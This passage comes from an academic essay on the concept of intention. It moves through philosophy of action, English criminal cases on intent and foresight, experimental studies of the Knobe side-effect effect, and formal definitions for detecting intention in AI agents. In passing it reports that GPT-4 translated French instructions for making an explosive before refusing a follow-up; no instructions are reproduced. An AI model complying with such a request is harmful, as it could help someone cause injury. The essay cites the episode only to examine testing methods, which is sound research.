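| The typist makes ten copies | No, he doubts it | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| The player hits target 1 | No, she has to look | Yes | Not on Bratman's view | Yes |
| The runner wears out his shoes | No | No, he runs for other reasons | No | Probably |

None of the three features is present in every intentional act in the table. Even so, Bratman argues that a single state of mind connects plans with actions, since the player, the runner and the woman going to Glasgow all intend something. He is less sure about spontaneous acts. If someone unexpectedly throws him a ball and he catches it, he does so intentionally but may not have had any intention.

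Others go further. *Disjunctivism about Intending* holds that to act with the intention of doing something is either to do it intentionally or to try and fail, and that these two cases share no state of intention. Donnelly-Lazarov (2017), in *Intention in Criminal Law*, argues that criminal lawyers are wrong to assume that intention is a state of mind.

"Intentional" therefore seems unlikely to name one element that is present every time. More plausibly, several related features usually occur together, such as acting for a reason, guiding one's action towards a goal and carrying out a plan. This is still an element view, because we can describe each feature without mentioning accident, mistake or any other excuse.

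### When intention and excuse come apart

"Intentional" does not mean "without an excuse", because people sometimes have an excuse for what they did intentionally and sometimes have no excuse for what they did unintentionally.

Chan and Simester (2011), in *Four Functions of Mens Rea*, point out that a defendant who pleads duress or self-defence concedes that she had the mental state the offence requires, but gives another reason why she should not be convicted. Duff (2002), in *Rule-Violations and Wrongdoings*, similarly points out that a man who kills under a delusion may kill intentionally and still be entitled to an acquittal on grounds of insanity.

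Courts have sometimes tried to avoid this result. A man called Steane was in Germany with his family when the Second World War began, and threats against them induced him to make radio broadcasts for the Germans. After the war a jury convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy with intent to assist the enemy. The appeal court overturned the conviction in 1947, on the ground that he might have meant only to save his wife and children from a concentration camp. Duff reports that critics think the court was right to free Steane but gave the wrong reason. In their view, he did intend to help the enemy, but duress excused him. If his wish to save his family meant that he did not intend to help the enemy, then someone who broadcast only for the money did not intend it either.

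In *Lynch*, a 1975 case about a man who drove IRA gunmen to a murder, Lord Morris said that someone who obeys a threat acts intentionally because there is a moment when he decides whether to submit. Duff doubts that intention always requires such a moment. When an old man drops his shopping and Duff picks it up for him, Duff intends to help, though he is not aware of having decided anything. Lord Morris's conclusion holds without his premise, because Lynch drove the car to avoid being shot, and that is enough to make his driving intentional.

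The hardest case is *R v Kingston* (1994). Another man invited Kingston to his flat and secretly gave him coffee containing drugs that lowered his inhibitions. The man then led him to a room where a fifteen-year-old boy lay drugged and unconscious, and Kingston indecently assaulted the boy. Kingston did not deny that he knew what he was doing. His only defence was that he would not have done it if nobody had drugged him. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because it did not regard his intent as criminal. The House of Lords restored it. Lord Mustill said that *mens rea* requires only the mental element in the definition of the offence, whether or not the defendant was morally to blame.

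Chan and Simester think the Lords were right that Kingston had the intention, but they question whether he deserved to be convicted. They suggest that the law might create an excuse for such rare cases, although the Lords saw that this would be hard to define. People can therefore agree that Kingston acted intentionally but disagree about whether he was to blame, which would make no sense if "intentionally" meant that he had no excuse.

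Negligence also shows that a person can lack an excuse for something he did not do intentionally. A driver reading a message on his phone fails to see a cyclist and knocks her down. He has no acceptable excuse, but he did not hit her intentionally. Chan and Simester note that negligence can be a form of fault even though it need not involve any particular state of mind.

### A shorter list

An exclusion theorist has a good reply to all these cases, which is that "intentional" may rule out only accident, mistake and inadvertence. Other excuses, such as duress, would then be irrelevant to whether an act is intentional. Steane did not broadcast through accident, mistake or inadvertence, so he broadcast intentionally, and the same goes for Lynch and Kingston. The negligent driver hit the cyclist through inadvertence, so he did not do so intentionally.

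The reply gives the right answers, but it cannot explain the whole list by appeal to excuses. The driver's inadvertence prevents his act from being intentional even though it does not excuse him, so it must be on the list for some other reason. The obvious reason is that he neither knew he was about to hit anyone nor was trying to, which is also the reason Smith's hammer suggested for accident and mistake. An exclusion theorist can still insist that the list comes first and that the missing knowledge or aim only describes what its members happen to have in common. But that does not explain why people put accident, mistake and inadvertence on the list and left duress off.

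The short list also makes too many things count as intentional. The climber did not mistake one thing for another, and he was not careless about the rope. If "accident" covers his case, it is because he did not loosen his grip as part of trying to do anything, which brings back the positive feature. Nobody hiccups intentionally, yet people do not hiccup by mistake or inadvertently, and it would be odd to call a hiccup an accident. To exclude hiccups, the theorist would have to bring in the idea of control, as with Hyman's definition of "voluntary".

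The list also does not explain further intentions. Chan and Simester point out that someone who picks up a glass of beer from a bar has done everything outwardly required for theft. He is a thief only if he is dishonest and means to keep it from its owner. Buying fertiliser is not wrong in itself, but buying it intending to make a bomb is a crime under the Terrorism Act 2006. In such cases the intention is part of what makes the act wrong. A prosecutor who says that the buyer intended to make a bomb is not ruling out an accident, since the buyer has not made a bomb.

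The short list reasonably summarizes what people usually deny when they say somebody did something intentionally, but it is a much weaker account of intention.

### Foreseen results

Results that people foresee but do not aim at are harder for the element view to explain. In 1867 a man called Barrett tried to free some friends from prison by exploding a bomb against the wall, and killed twelve people who lived nearby. Suppose he was certain that the explosion would kill them. He did not plant the bomb to kill anyone, and his plan would not have failed if everyone had survived. But it is natural to say he killed them intentionally.

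Jeremy Bentham called such results "obliquely" intentional. Duff prefers to say that Barrett did not *intend* the deaths but brought them about *intentionally*. For Duff, people intend only what they act in order to bring about, but they also bring about intentionally any expected side effects that gave them a reason not to act. Bratman similarly holds that a marathon runner can wear out his shoes intentionally without intending to, and he too explains the distinction by responsibility. On his account, people use "intends" to explain and predict behaviour, so it should apply only where someone is disposed to plan and act accordingly, and the runner is not looking for ways to wear out his shoes. But people use "intentionally" partly to decide what a person must answer for.

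The law has found it difficult to keep the two ideas apart. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman poured petrol through a rival's letterbox and lit it, hoping to frighten her into leaving town, and killed the rival's two daughters. The trial judge told the jury that Hyam had the intention required for murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The House of Lords upheld her conviction by three to two, though the judges disagreed about what "intention" meant. In *Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge required something closer to certainty. He said that a man who boards a plane he knows is bound for Manchester clearly intends to go there, even if he wants only to escape from London. Duff replies that a man who takes the first available plane goes to Manchester intentionally but does not intend to, because his plan would not fail if the plane landed at Luton instead.

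The leading case is now the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). According to E-Law Resources' summary, Woollin threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The trial judge said the jury could find the necessary intention if Woollin must have realised that there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. The judge should have asked whether Woollin foresaw death or serious injury as virtually certain, and his reference to a substantial risk had blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

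Lawyers still disagree about whether this test defines intention or only governs how a jury may infer it. Legum's summary quotes Lord Steyn as saying that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which makes such foresight a kind of intention. A student guide by PastPaperHero instead treats the test as a rule of evidence that allows, but does not require, a jury to infer intention from foresight. The dispute is old. The commentary *Woollin: More on Foresight and All That* reads *Moloney* as generally treating foresight only as evidence, with an exception for results that the defendant thought inevitable.

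Taken literally, Lord Steyn's words mean that legal intention covers both aiming at a result and being virtually certain of it. Its scope also varies from one offence to another. Duff notes that someone who means only to injure a person seriously is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but not of attempted murder if the victim survives, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill. Two years after *Hyam*, the Court of Appeal held that an attempt required the defendant to have decided to bring about the result, so far as he could, and that even foreseeing it as highly probable was not enough.

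Using "intention" for both aiming at a death and being certain that it will happen counts only against the version of the element view on which the word always names the same thing. It does not support the exclusion view, because both are positive states of mind, and a jury can find either without considering a list of excuses.

### Marks in the snow

Duff's account of "intentionally" raises a further problem for the element view, because he does not think foresight is enough to make an action intentional. Suppose he crosses a snow-covered lawn, knowing that he will leave footprints. If nobody has any reason to care about the snow, Duff thinks it is false, and not just odd, to say that he marks it intentionally. He rejects the reply Searle would give, that the statement is true but not worth making, because he thinks "intentional" means more than "not unintentional". For Duff, saying that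 someone did something intentionally means that she must answer for it, and nobody has to answer for marking snow that no one cares about.

This counts against the exclusion view, since Duff knows he is marking the snow and does not do it by accident or by mistake. But it also means that no fact about the agent's mind settles whether she brought about a side effect intentionally. In another of Duff's examples, an examiner fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will ruin the student's career. You may say that he ruined her career intentionally, though perhaps with good reason. He may reply that he did not, because an examiner's job is to judge the thesis and her career was not his concern. Duff thinks you and the examiner agree about what he knew and wanted, but disagree about what he was responsible for.

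This brings back part of Hart's idea of ascription, but as a claim about a person's status, which Geach's point about "if" clauses does not affect. Duff has more difficulty with people who are not answerable at all. A toddler who looks at her father and tips her porridge onto the floor does it intentionally, although nobody can properly ask her to justify it. Duff could reply that she aimed to tip it out, and that answerability matters only for side effects. That would fit his view that aiming is the central case, but he would have to give up his claim that calling an act intentional always ascribes responsibility for it.

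Duff also thinks that good and bad side effects differ. In his view, an employer who opens a factory in an area of high unemployment only because labour is cheap there does not intentionally help the unemployed, even if he knows they will benefit. But if he knew the factory would harm them, he would be harming them intentionally. In both cases he foresees the effect without aiming at it, so if ordinary speakers agree with Duff, "intentionally" does not depend only on what is in the agent's mind, at least for side effects.

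## How people judge whether an act was intentional

To test whether views like Duff's of the employer match how other people use "intentionally", psychologists tell people short stories and ask whether a character acted intentionally. The early results supported an element view with several elements, but a later experiment, with a case very like Duff's, made that view harder to defend.

### Five components

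In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published studies of what people mean by "intentionally", which *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes in detail. In one study, participants rated 20 short descriptions of behaviour from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). About half first read a definition that mentioned having a reason and choosing to act. Any two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the definition made no difference to how much people agreed, so they seem to have already shared an idea of intentional action. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar) reports two repetitions of this study, the larger with 817 people, which also found high agreement and no effect of the definition.

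Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty gave only synonyms, such as "on purpose". Nearly all the other meaningful definitions mentioned at least one of four things:

- an intention or decision to do the act (51%)
- beliefs about the act or its consequences (39%)
- a desire for some outcome (27%)
- awareness of the act while doing it (23%)

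Nobody mentioned all four, and nobody mentioned skill, but skill affected how people judged particular cases. In one story, a novice at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, and then misses badly when he tries again. Most people (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16% said he hit it intentionally the first time. In a version where he hit it twice in a row, 55% said the first hit was intentional.

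In a second story, people distinguished trying to do something from doing it intentionally. David flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a film, and it lands on tails. When he wanted to see the film and knew that tails meant going, 81% of people said he had tried to get tails. This fell to 21% when he had the desire without the knowledge, and to 31% when he had the knowledge without the desire. When he had the desire, the knowledge and a practised ability to make coins land as he liked, 76% said he got tails intentionally, compared with 3% when he had the desire and knowledge but had never done better than chance.

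These results favour an element view because people's answers depended on facts about David even though he had nothing to excuse, since going to a film is not wrong. An exclusion theorist could add luck to the list of things that "intentionally" rules out, and say that the unskilled David succeeded by luck. But this addition depends on the positive element, because the lucky flip differs from the skilled one only in David's ability.

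The definitions are weaker evidence. Asking people what a word means encourages them to say what it names rather than what it rules out, and a student who writes "he meant to do it" may mean only that it was not an accident. The case for including awareness also rests mainly on the definitions, since every version of the coin story implied that David knew what he was doing.

Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, reports further studies that bear on Anscombe's question "Why?". One group of students rated how intentional 20 behaviours were, and another group explained them. The ratings almost perfectly predicted whether people would explain a behaviour by the agent's reasons or by mere causes. Malle then tested two behaviours that could be intentional or unintentional, such as Anne's driving above the speed limit. People judged the behaviour intentional when he gave a reason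 for it and unintentional when he gave a cause. Ordinary speakers do seem to connect intentional action with reasons much as Anscombe did, though she was not making a claim about surveys.

### The chairman and the environment

Malle and Knobe had concluded that people call a result intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, called this conclusion too hasty. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits, but in one it will also harm the environment and in the other it will also help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the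 environment is harmed or helped as predicted.

Knobe asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved and whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. Most people said that he harmed it intentionally but did not help it intentionally. Knobe then wrote a second pair of stories to check that this result was not specific to companies and pollution. In these, a lieutenant cares only about capturing a hill. His order sends soldiers into the enemy's line of fire in one version and takes them out of it in the other.

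*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) is the largest study to present the chairman's case to a random sample. It used a panel survey that represents the population of Germany. The table shows the share of people who said the agent brought about the side effect intentionally.

| Story and sample | People | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
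| Chairman, Manhattan park | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant, Manhattan park | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, random sample in Germany | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |

The effect also held up in *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated 28 published findings in psychology and replicated only 15. The project put the chairman's case to 7,982 people in many countries and asked for ratings on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help. Relative to the spread of the answers, this difference was larger than Knobe's.

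At least one study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect. It gave 416 Iranian students one of 16 stories each, with 26 students per story. The small groups are unlikely to be the whole reason, because Knobe found a clear difference with his lieutenant story using only 42 people. The stories, the translation or the population may matter more. The chairman result is about as secure as any in this field, but it may not extend to every story in which somebody ignores a side effect.

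### Responsibility in the meaning of the word

The chairman, like Duff's employer, has the same attitude to the good effect as to the bad one, so his state of mind alone cannot explain why people answer differently. The five components do not explain the difference either, since he has no desire to harm or help the environment.

The cases differ in whether the side effect is good or bad, and so in how people assess the agent. In Knobe's experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say that he acted intentionally. This suggests that calling a side effect intentional is partly a way of holding someone responsible for it, as Duff thinks.

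Knobe calculated his correlation across the good and bad stories together, which makes it less informative than it looks. Blame for the harm was high and praise for the help was low, so people's answers about the chairman's responsibility and his intentions would have been correlated even if the first had not influenced the second. The German study avoids this problem by comparing answers within each story. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who said that he harmed the environment intentionally gave him an average of 5.3 for blame, against 3.7 from people who said that he did not. The corresponding averages for praise in the helpful story were 3.9 and 2.3. The connection is therefore real, but people may call the harm intentional because they blame him, or blame him more because they think it intentional.

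Blame is also loosely connected to judgments about intention. The 110 Germans who denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally still blamed him a fair amount, which fits Geach's point that people can hold someone liable for something without thinking he did it on purpose.

The short list of exclusions does no better here than with Duff's footprints in the snow, since it implies that the chairman helped the environment intentionally, and most people say he didn't. An exclusion theorist could reply that different things defeat blame and credit. Indifference doesn't excuse someone who does harm, but it defeats a claim to credit for doing good. "Intentionally" might then rule out whatever would defeat blame when the effect is bad, and whatever would defeat credit when it is good. This version fits the chairman results well, but it also predicts that the difference will disappear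 when neither blame nor credit is in question, and an experiment about a drink suggests that it doesn't.

People seem to use "intention" differently from "intentionally". In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra (2006) argue that people apply "intention" according to what they believe about the agent's mind, but apply "intentionally" partly according to whether the act was good or bad. This is close to the distinction Duff and Bratman drew between intending a result and bringing it about intentionally. "Intention" could therefore still name something in the agent, even if the chairman case shows that "intentionally" does not.

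### Rival explanations

Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman offered an explanation, in the spirit of Grice, based on what people imply in conversation. If you say that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, you seem to imply that he is not to blame. On their account, people who blame him therefore say that he did it intentionally, although the word has no moral content. In his reply, Knobe notes that Adams and Steadman accept his findings about how people talk and question only what those findings show about the concept.

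People had another way to express their disapproval, which weakens this explanation. Both Knobe and the German researchers also asked people to rate the chairman's blame, and the German researchers did so before asking whether he acted intentionally. Someone who had just given him the maximum blame rating could then say that he did not act intentionally without seeming to excuse him, yet nine in ten said that he did. Knobe also tested wording without "intentionally". People found it more natural to say that the chairman harmed the environment *in order to* increase profits than that he helped it in order to increase profits. The conversational account would need a separate explanation for this difference.

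Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposes instead that people think in terms of costs and benefits. On this view, people judge that someone who accepts a cost to gain a benefit incurs the cost intentionally, but they don't judge an extra benefit that comes along with it to be intentional. They see harm to the environment as a cost of the chairman's profits and help to the environment as an extra benefit.

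One experiment tested whether blame explains these judgments by using a story with no moral issue in it. A thirsty man called Joe orders the largest smoothie a shop sells. In one version, the cashier tells him that it comes in a free commemorative cup. In the other, the cashier tells him that the price has gone up by a dollar. Either way, Joe says that he doesn't care and just wants the biggest smoothie. People were much more willing to say that he intentionally paid the extra dollar than that he intentionally got the cup. Nobody blames Joe for paying a dollar, so blame cannot explain the difference.

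Machery's account fits Joe better than the chairman. Joe pays the extra dollar himself, but the chairman says that he does not care about the environment at all, so only readers of the story would count harming it as a cost. Machery can say that readers count costs as they see them, but then their values still affect what they call intentional. There is also a simpler explanation of Joe's case. He has to hand over the dollar as a means to getting his drink, whereas he does not have to do anything about the cup. If that is why people answer as they do, the dollar is not a side effect, and we learn less about the chairman from the experiment.

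Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer think that people's wish to blame the chairman distorts their judgment. On this view, people have an ordinary psychological concept of intentional action but misapply it because they are annoyed with him. Liane Young and her colleagues tested one form of this idea in 2006 by giving the stories to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for emotional reactions. The patients showed the usual difference between harm and help, so the effect probably does not depend on a normal flash of anger. A less emotional wish to blame the chairman could still distort their answers.

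The German results also count somewhat against this view. If evaluations of the chairman drove judgments of intention directly, the two should vary together more closely than they did. Women blamed the chairman more than men did for the harm, but they were not reliably more likely to say that he caused it intentionally. First-generation immigrants were about 11 percentage points more likely than natives to say that he helped the environment intentionally, but they did not praise him more. The comparison between men and women is not decisive, however, because 90% of people already said the harm was intentional, which left little room for a difference.

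*A simple definition of ‘intentionally’* offers the explanation most favourable to the element view. It holds that people call a result intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it or wanted to avoid it. The harm depended on the chairman's indifference, because he would have stopped the programme if he had cared about the environment as people expect him to. The help did not, because he would have gone ahead whether he cared or not. So a single positive relation between the agent's attitude and the result can give different answers in the two cases.

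This also explains why morality seems to affect the answers. The alternative people think of, such as a chairman who cares, depends on what they regard as normal. Breaking a norm affects many other kinds of judgment too (Kirfel and Phillips 2022), so we may not need a special theory of "intentionally". The paper that proposes the definition tested it in stories with unusual causal structures. Judgments of what caused a result and of whether it was intentional closely followed each other, and the effect of breaking a norm changed with the causal structure as the definition predicts.

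Uttich (2010) discusses whether the chairman effect shows that people do not understand minds as a scientist would, in order to predict and explain behaviour. The effect need not show this, because breaking a norm is itself evidence about a person's mind. Most people avoid harming the environment if they can, so someone who goes ahead with a programme that harms it reveals more about his priorities than someone who goes ahead with one that helps it. This reasoning is sound in general, but the chairman has already stated his priorities in the same words in both stories.

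The causal account seems the best of these, since it explains judgments about the chairman without assuming that people are mistaken. But it also partly supports the exclusion theorist, because on this account people judge what would have happened if the chairman had cared as he should. Whether he acted "intentionally" can therefore depend on a standard for how agents ought to behave as well as on what he wanted.

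### Whether people share one concept

All these explanations assume that people mean the same thing by "intentionally". Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski questioned this assumption in 2007. They gave the same people both chairman stories and found three groups of roughly equal size. One group said the chairman acted intentionally in both stories, one said in neither, and only the third showed Knobe's pattern. In their explanations, people who answered "both" tended to mention what the chairman knew, while those who answered "neither" tended to mention what he was trying to achieve. Nichols and Ulatowski concluded that people differ in stable ways in how they interpret the word.

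Fiery Cushman and Alfred Mele suggested a year later that there are "two and a half" folk concepts of intentional action. On one, a result is intentional if the agent believed his act would have it. On another, he must also have wanted it. The half is a rule for bad acts: many people who otherwise require desire seem to count a harm as intentional if the agent merely foresaw it. An element view can accommodate this, since belief and desire are both positive features. But its defenders would have to say that "intentionally" names different features for different speakers and, for some speakers, different features in good and bad cases.

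The German figures limit how much such differences can explain. The researchers assigned people to the stories at random, so the two groups should be similar. If 90.5% of people call the harm intentional and only 7.5% call the help intentional, at least 83% would give different answers to the two stories when asked about each separately. At most about one person in thirteen can be using "intentionally" for everything the agent foresaw, and at most about one in ten can be using it only for what the agent wanted.

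This can be reconciled with Nichols and Ulatowski's three groups. People who see both stories side by side may notice that the chairman's attitude is the same in each and try to be consistent. If so, the groups reflect what people decide when they compare the stories, as well as what they already meant by the word. Language may also matter, since the survey was in German.

Smaller differences between groups remain. The gap between the answers to the two stories was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other people. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They still conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of everyone's answers.

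### Agents that are not individual people

Michael and Szigeti (2019), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, used the same method but replaced the chairman with a group, even though it is less clear that a group has a mind. People were again more willing to say that the group brought about a side effect intentionally when it was bad than when it was good, and more willing to blame the group than to praise it. This held even when the questions were about the group as a whole rather than its individual members. People evidently call a company's act intentional without first settling whether the company has a mind.

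In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave participants a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser. Participants were willing to say that the system knew of the risk and to blame it, more so when the story gave it more sophisticated abilities. This suggests that people look for something like a positive capacity before they blame a machine. But the experiment concerned recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk, so it does not show whether people would call the poisoning intentional.

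If calling an act intentional were only a way of assigning responsibility, people should be as reluctant to say it of agents they regard as exempt as they are to hold those agents responsible. *Many Labs 2* includes a rough test. In one story a man knocks over a tray of glasses and hurts a baby, and in another the baby does so and hurts the man. On seven-point scales, participants rated the man 5.41 for responsibility and 3.62 for acting intentionally, and the baby 3.77 and 2.73. Relative to the spread of the answers, the gap between man and baby was nearly twice as large for responsibility as for intentionality. People therefore seem to treat these as related but separate questions. However, the stories change the victim as well as the agent, and knocking over a tray sounds like an accident in both.

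### What surveys can settle

These experiments are good evidence that most people, at least in the countries where the effect is well established, do not reserve "intentionally" for what an agent aims at, but do not apply it to everything he foresees either. A philosopher who claims that the ordinary word always works in one of these ways is mistaken.

People's answers about the chairman are not evidence about his mind. Knobe stipulated that the chairman expected the side effect and did not care about it, so no number of answers from people in the park could show that he secretly wanted to damage the environment. Malle and Knobe (2001) set aside what desires and intentions really are and study only how people use the concepts to interpret behaviour. Knobe likewise says that ordinary language is not a "court of final appeal", since we might conclude that side effects are really unintentional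 whatever people call them.

The percentages also do not show whether moral judgment is part of the concept of intentional action or interferes with its use. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe distinguishes two views. Either people's basic ability to understand minds is free of morality and something else distorts the results, or moral judgment is part of that ability. Both views predict that people will say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. People's answers after comparing the two stories are more direct evidence. If most people then wanted to change one of their answers, that would suggest a mistake, and Nichols and Ulatowski's results indicate that some would.

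The distinction matters in practice because Malle and Nelson recommend that the law use "intention" and "intentionally" as ordinary people understand them. They argue that jurors already share these concepts, and that a slightly different legal definition would only confuse them. This argument is persuasive for cases like David's coin, where people agree and respond to the right facts, but less persuasive for side effects. If a court left "intentionally" to its ordinary meaning, whether a defendant was found to have brought about a result intentionally would depend partly on how bad the result was, and might also depend on who was on the jury. In the German study's statistical model, female managers who were native to Germany and had no religious affiliation had a 97% chance of calling the harm intentional and a 1% chance of calling the help intentional. For religious men who were first-generation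 immigrants with young children, the figures were 71% and 43%.

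## Tests for intention in artificial systems

People's willingness to call the acts of companies or machines intentional doesn't show that either has intentions. On the element view, anyone who claims an artificial system acted intentionally has to find the element that "intentional" names, or at least a state that plays the same role in the system as that element does in a person. Computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several ways to look for one.

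### Guaranteeing the outcome

Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition of intention on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other act would make that other act just as good for the agent. This defines the intention with which an agent acts, which Duff calls a further intention, rather than a plan for the future.

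The definition develops an earlier one that Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, someone intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his act made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis would still plant the bomb if it could affect only Rufus, but he wouldn't if it could affect only Sibella, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

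The rough version fails if Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. He would plant the bomb for either death alone, so neither death is necessary for him to act, and the rough version implies that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider sets of outcomes. If one death were guaranteed whether or not he acted, Louis would still gain 50 by planting the bomb, but if both were guaranteed, he would have no reason to plant it. He intends both deaths because together they are the smallest set whose guarantee removes his reason to act.

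Ward and colleagues' formula applies to policies, which are rules for choosing acts. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative it could have followed, and EU the expected utility of a policy, which is the average value of its results weighted by their probability. The agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set Y for which

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as π would have left it)

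and no smaller part of Y would do. The last condition keeps out side effects, which could otherwise get into the set alongside outcomes that do give the agent a reason.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference with Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Their example has no figures, but suppose Bob values the money at 100, the loss of the garage at −30, the loss of Alice's car at −10, and the risk of lighting the fire at −5. Lighting the fire is then worth 100 − 30 − 10 − 5 = 55 to him, and not lighting it is worth 0. The table shows what not lighting it would be worth if one of the results were going to happen anyway.

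| Guaranteed result | Value of not lighting the fire | At least 55? | Does Bob intend the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The garage burns down | 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The insurer pays | 100 | Yes | Yes, as his end |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −10 | No | No |

Bob intends to lose the garage but not the car, even though he dislikes losing the garage more. If lightning were about to strike the garage, he would get the money without lighting the fire. If a falling tree were about to crush the car, he would still need to light the fire to get it. Guaranteeing both the payment and the loss of the car would also remove his reason to light the fire, since not lighting it would then be worth 90. But guaranteeing the payment alone is enough, so the loss of the car does not belong in the smallest set.

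The full definition also fixes outcomes only in circumstances where the agent affected them. Suppose a recommendation algorithm is rewarded whenever a user keeps watching, and one user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm gets its reward but does not intend this result, because the user would have counted as watching whatever it recommended.

This is a version of the element view, since the definition refers to an agent's beliefs, its preferences and its reason for choosing one policy over another, and not to excuses. But it is narrower than the ordinary use of "intentionally". Ward and colleagues call the destruction of the car unintentional although Bob knew it would happen, whereas Duff would say that Bob destroyed it intentionally without intending to. Ward and colleagues use Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent in algorithms as a yardstick. Ashton wanted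 such a definition to allow for indirectly intended side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when somebody blows up a plane for the insurance, but Ward and colleagues deliberately leave these out.

### What the modeller decides

Applying either definition requires a list of the acts that were open to the agent, and what the agent counts as intending can depend on that list. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who chooses between two jobs with the same pay and takes the one that will impress his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. The results differ because "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" are different questions. Anyone who reports what a system intended should therefore also report the alternatives they compared its act with.

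The list matters even more when the question is whether the agent intended the act itself. On their account, an agent intends an act if it had at least one alternative and expected none of its alternatives to turn out better. An epileptic does not intend a seizure because he has no alternative. They say that whether someone intends what he does with a gun to his head depends on whether we count dying as one of his options. They also say that Davidson's unnerved climber did not intend to let go, because he had no alternative at that moment.

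The definition gives the right answer about the climber, but only because the modeller has already decided that he had lost control of his hand. Similarly, if a loose wire makes a robot's arm jerk and the jerk happens to be the best available move, the definition counts it as intended unless the modeller knows about the wire and leaves the robot only one option. So the definition relies on an account of control that it does not contain. It also assumes that agents always do what they expect to be best, which makes it hard to describe someone who intentionally takes a third drink while thinking it would be better not to.

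### Watching what changes

Engineers usually cannot read a system's beliefs and preferences directly, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that refers only to behaviour. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and guaranteeing less would not have had the same effect, the system intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree when the system would choose the best policy after every such guarantee and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly better result.

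Their demonstrations used systems that are now several generations old, so mainly their method is of interest. In the video game CoinRun, earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, the agent did not intend to get the coin, though its designers had meant it to. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them, so by the same definition it did intend to get them.

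A demonstration with GPT-4, a 2023 language model, shows how the method can mislead. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied literally, the definition implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach him, since it refused once his knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge. Language models generally pose this difficulty, because the usual way to guarantee something in a conversation is to state it in the prompt, and the wording may itself change the response.

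The behavioural definition also applies to very simple devices. If sunshine keeps a room at 20 degrees, a thermostat leaves the heating off. By this definition, the thermostat seems to intend to warm the room, because it changed its behaviour when the outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. The test is therefore better for identifying what an agent intends than for showing that something is an agent.

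### Steering towards a collision

Another method measures how strongly a system's behaviour favours an outcome. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), applies it to agents in Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent chooses an act in each state of its environment, and the state and the act together determine the probabilities of what happens next. The method is for systems that learned their behaviour and have no explicitly stored intentions, unlike some older programs, whose intentions an investigator can look up.

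Suppose that a car is approaching a pedestrian. A policy designed to hit her would succeed with a probability of 0.9, a policy designed to avoid her would still hit her with a probability of 0.1, and the car's actual policy hits her with a probability of 0.7. Cano Córdoba calls the gap between the two extremes the car's *agency*, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The *intention quotient* measures how far up that gap the car's own policy lies:

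(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

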